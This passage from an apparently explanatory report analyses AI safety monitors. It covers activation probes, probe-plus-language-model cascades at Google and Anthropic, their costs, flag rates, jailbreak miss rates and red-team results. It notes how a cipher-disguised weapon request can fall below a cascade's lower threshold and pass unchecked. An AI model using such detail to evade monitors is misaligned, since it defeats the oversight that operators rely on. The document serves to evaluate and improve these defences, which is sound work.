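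SIREN also caught more harmful reasoning than a specialised version of Qwen3Guard when both judged the text as it was being written. But that test used only harmful examples, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

### A small network on the last layer

Khatri and colleagues trained their six-layer network separately on each of three datasets and tested it on held-out texts from the same dataset. They did not test it on an unfamiliar dataset.

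| Dataset | Approximate size | F1 of the network | Best guard model listed | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 100,000 | 99.1% | none | none |
| BeaverTails | 364,000 | 82.7% | 89.9% (BeaverDam) | 71.8% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 26,000 | 83.5% | 81.9% (WildGuard) | 76.8% |

Khatri and colleagues left out the disguised half of WildJailbreak because they wanted to classify the intent of plain requests, so the 99.1% isn't evidence that the network can recognise jailbreaks. They give no guard model's score on this dataset, so readers can't tell whether 99.1% is unusually good or the task is easy.

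For the other two datasets, the guard models' scores come from earlier papers rather than new runs. Differences in test texts or scoring could explain a gap of one or two points, such as the network's lead over WildGuard on AEGIS 2.0. The network's seven-point deficit to BeaverDam is harder to explain this way.

The paper also describes the best-performing models on BeaverTails as more than 1,000 times larger than its network. This is true of GPT-4 at its estimated size, but BeaverDam, with seven billion parameters, is about 560 times the size of the 12.6-million-parameter network. Neither ratio counts the eight-billion-parameter model needed to produce the activations.

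### What a cost comparison should include

How much computation an activation detector saves depends mainly on whether the model it uses is already running. Jiao and colleagues say that a guard model needs about four times as much computation as SIREN. Their formula counts the generation of a four-token verdict for the guard and a single pass through the model for SIREN, but it omits the computation needed to read the 128 input tokens.

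Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A guard with four billion parameters that reads 128 tokens and writes four therefore needs about a trillion operations. There are two ways to run SIREN on a model of the same size:

- If the operator runs the model only for SIREN, it still has to read all 128 tokens. The saving is then about 2%, although skipping the written verdict may save more time than this suggests.
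- If the model is already answering the user, SIREN adds only its own network of 14 million parameters. That is about 28 million operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of what the guard needs.

The figure of four describes neither case.

### Two thresholds and a second opinion

Guard models and other language models become affordable if they only have to judge some of the texts. In a *cascade*, a cheap detector scores everything and passes the doubtful cases to a costlier one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

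$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allowed} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{disallowed} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.20 and 0.85, the cascade passes two of the ten invented texts from the start of this report (the bread recipe and the menu), flags the requests for a nerve agent and for ransomware, and sends the other six to the language model. If the model classifies all six correctly, the cascade makes no mistakes, whereas no single threshold could separate these texts.

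Raising the lower threshold to 0.50 avoids two calls to the language model. But the weapon request hidden in a cipher scores 0.31, so it now passes without the language model checking it. A cascade can't catch a violation that the probe scores below the lower threshold, however good the language model is.

If a share $r$ of texts goes to the language model, the average cost per text is

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{probe}} + r \times c_{\text{language model}}$$

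The probe uses almost no compute, so the total compute depends almost entirely on $r$. In live traffic, where most texts are clearly harmless, $r$ can be much smaller than the 60% in this example.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues paired their selected probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained only the probe on their labelled texts about cyber-attacks, though the test texts came from other sources.

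| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless texts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

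Flash has the lower weighted error, mainly because the weighting gives so much weight to ordinary traffic. The probe is better on hard negatives, long attacks and known jailbreaks, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Neither is better on every kind of text, so combining them could improve on both.

The cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues also report a setting that sends 8% of texts to a language model and does better than either the probe or the language model alone. The two settings probably differ, because a fiftieth of the cost is only enough for Flash to classify about 2% of texts of average length. Beyond the best setting, sending more texts to Flash made the results worse, probably because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's verdict on texts where the probe was more reliable.

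The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the data don't firmly establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. One part of the paper describes choosing the thresholds on validation texts, but according to the discussion of the results, the reported curve comes from trying different thresholds on the test data. Kramár and colleagues consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it could still make the best point on the curve look slightly too good.

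Even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash, an operator would have little reason to run Flash on every prompt, because the cascade costs much less.

### Anthropic's production design

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 also starts with a probe, but the probe can't flag anything by itself. It monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic went to this second stage. The final score combines both detectors:

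$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a raw score that has not been converted to a probability, so it can be negative. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the final threshold is 0. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the exchange passes. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system flags the exchange, even though the classifier alone would have let it pass. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the language model's classification of a doubtful text replaces the probe's.

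The probe's weight is only slightly larger than the classifier's, but a score's influence also depends on how much it varies. If the probe's scores typically vary twice as much as the classifier's, they have more than twice the influence on the result.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the cost of four systems, with their version of the previous generation set to 100.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
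|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in compute uses the most compute-intensive system, at 150, as its baseline. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the previous generation and eightfold compared with the cascade of two classifiers. The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction, because newer and better-optimised classifiers had already reduced compute by a factor of about three. The new design accounts for the remaining factor of about 14.

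The probe helps most by replacing the first classifier in the older cascade. That classifier used about a third as much computation as the second, but it processed all traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the total computation. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computation to run.

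In tests by people paid to get past the safeguards, the new system had one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four. But this is weak evidence that it is more robust than the older systems. At the older cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would turn up at most one vulnerability about half the time, and at the previous generation's rate, about 12% of the time. The tests better support the claim that the new system is about as robust as the older ones.

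### Why different mistakes help

Averaging two scores keeps what they agree on and cancels part of what they don't. Suppose two detectors are equally good. Both score disallowed texts 3 units higher than allowed ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

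The distance between the two classes is still 3, so a smaller standard deviation means less overlap. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate (FPR).

| Detectors | Disallowed texts caught |
|---|---|
| One detector | 75% |
| Two, correlation 0.9 | 77% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 87% |
| Two, uncorrelated | 97% |

A second detector is hardly worth running if it makes nearly the same mistakes as the first. A guard model and a probe are more likely to make different mistakes because they process the text differently. For example, the guard model can correct some of the probe's extra false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

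Cunningham and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. On their red-teaming exchanges, the probe's ranking correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's ranking did. The probe and the larger classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two classifiers did together. Low correlation alone would not make a detector useful in a combination, since random scores would also correlate weakly with the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly favours all the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

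Combining detectors doesn't always help, though. Jiao and colleagues trained a network to combine SIREN detectors from different models. The best combination of three reached an average F1 of 87.7%, one point above the best single detector. But combining the detectors from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 85.2%, lower than either detector alone (86.7% and 86.3%). The combining network may have fitted chance patterns in its training data, a risk that a fixed average avoids.

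### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 and found a flag rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025. They call the test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without affecting what users see.

The new design can't account for most of this drop, because the paper's own version of the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Both systems without a probe refused less than 0.05%. Compared with those two, the new system refuses slightly more often but uses much less compute.

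Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries, so it isn't strictly an FPR. If a share $\pi$ of queries is disallowed, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

Suppose the TPR is 80%. If one query in 10,000 is disallowed, correct flags make up 0.008 percentage points of the 0.05% flag rate, and the FPR is about 0.042%. If one in 2,000 is disallowed, the FPR is only about 0.01%. In practice, the flag rate is an upper limit on the FPR, which could be much lower.

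Some kinds of work trigger far more flags than average. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safety classifiers used to trigger 42% of the time on FrontierBench, a benchmark of model capabilities, but trigger 5% of the time with Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026.

### Who uses activation probes in production

Google and Anthropic both say they use activation probes in deployed models, though the evidence comes mostly from the companies. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber-attack requests in public versions of Gemini, but they don't report how much live traffic these probes flag. Cunningham and colleagues say Anthropic uses its probe-and-classifier system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) lists both companies as users of cascades that combine probes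 with classifiers, but it summarizes published research and doesn't independently verify the companies' claims.

Public descriptions are less specific for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, a phrase that could cover detectors with or without a probe. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the same model's protections against cyber-attacks include a probe that screens the activations of all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language model trained as a classifier.

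A cascade can also work without activations. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2025 safeguards as a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and, if it is, a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges rather than sensitive topics, so a biology teacher would probably trigger OpenAI's second check much more often than Anthropic's.
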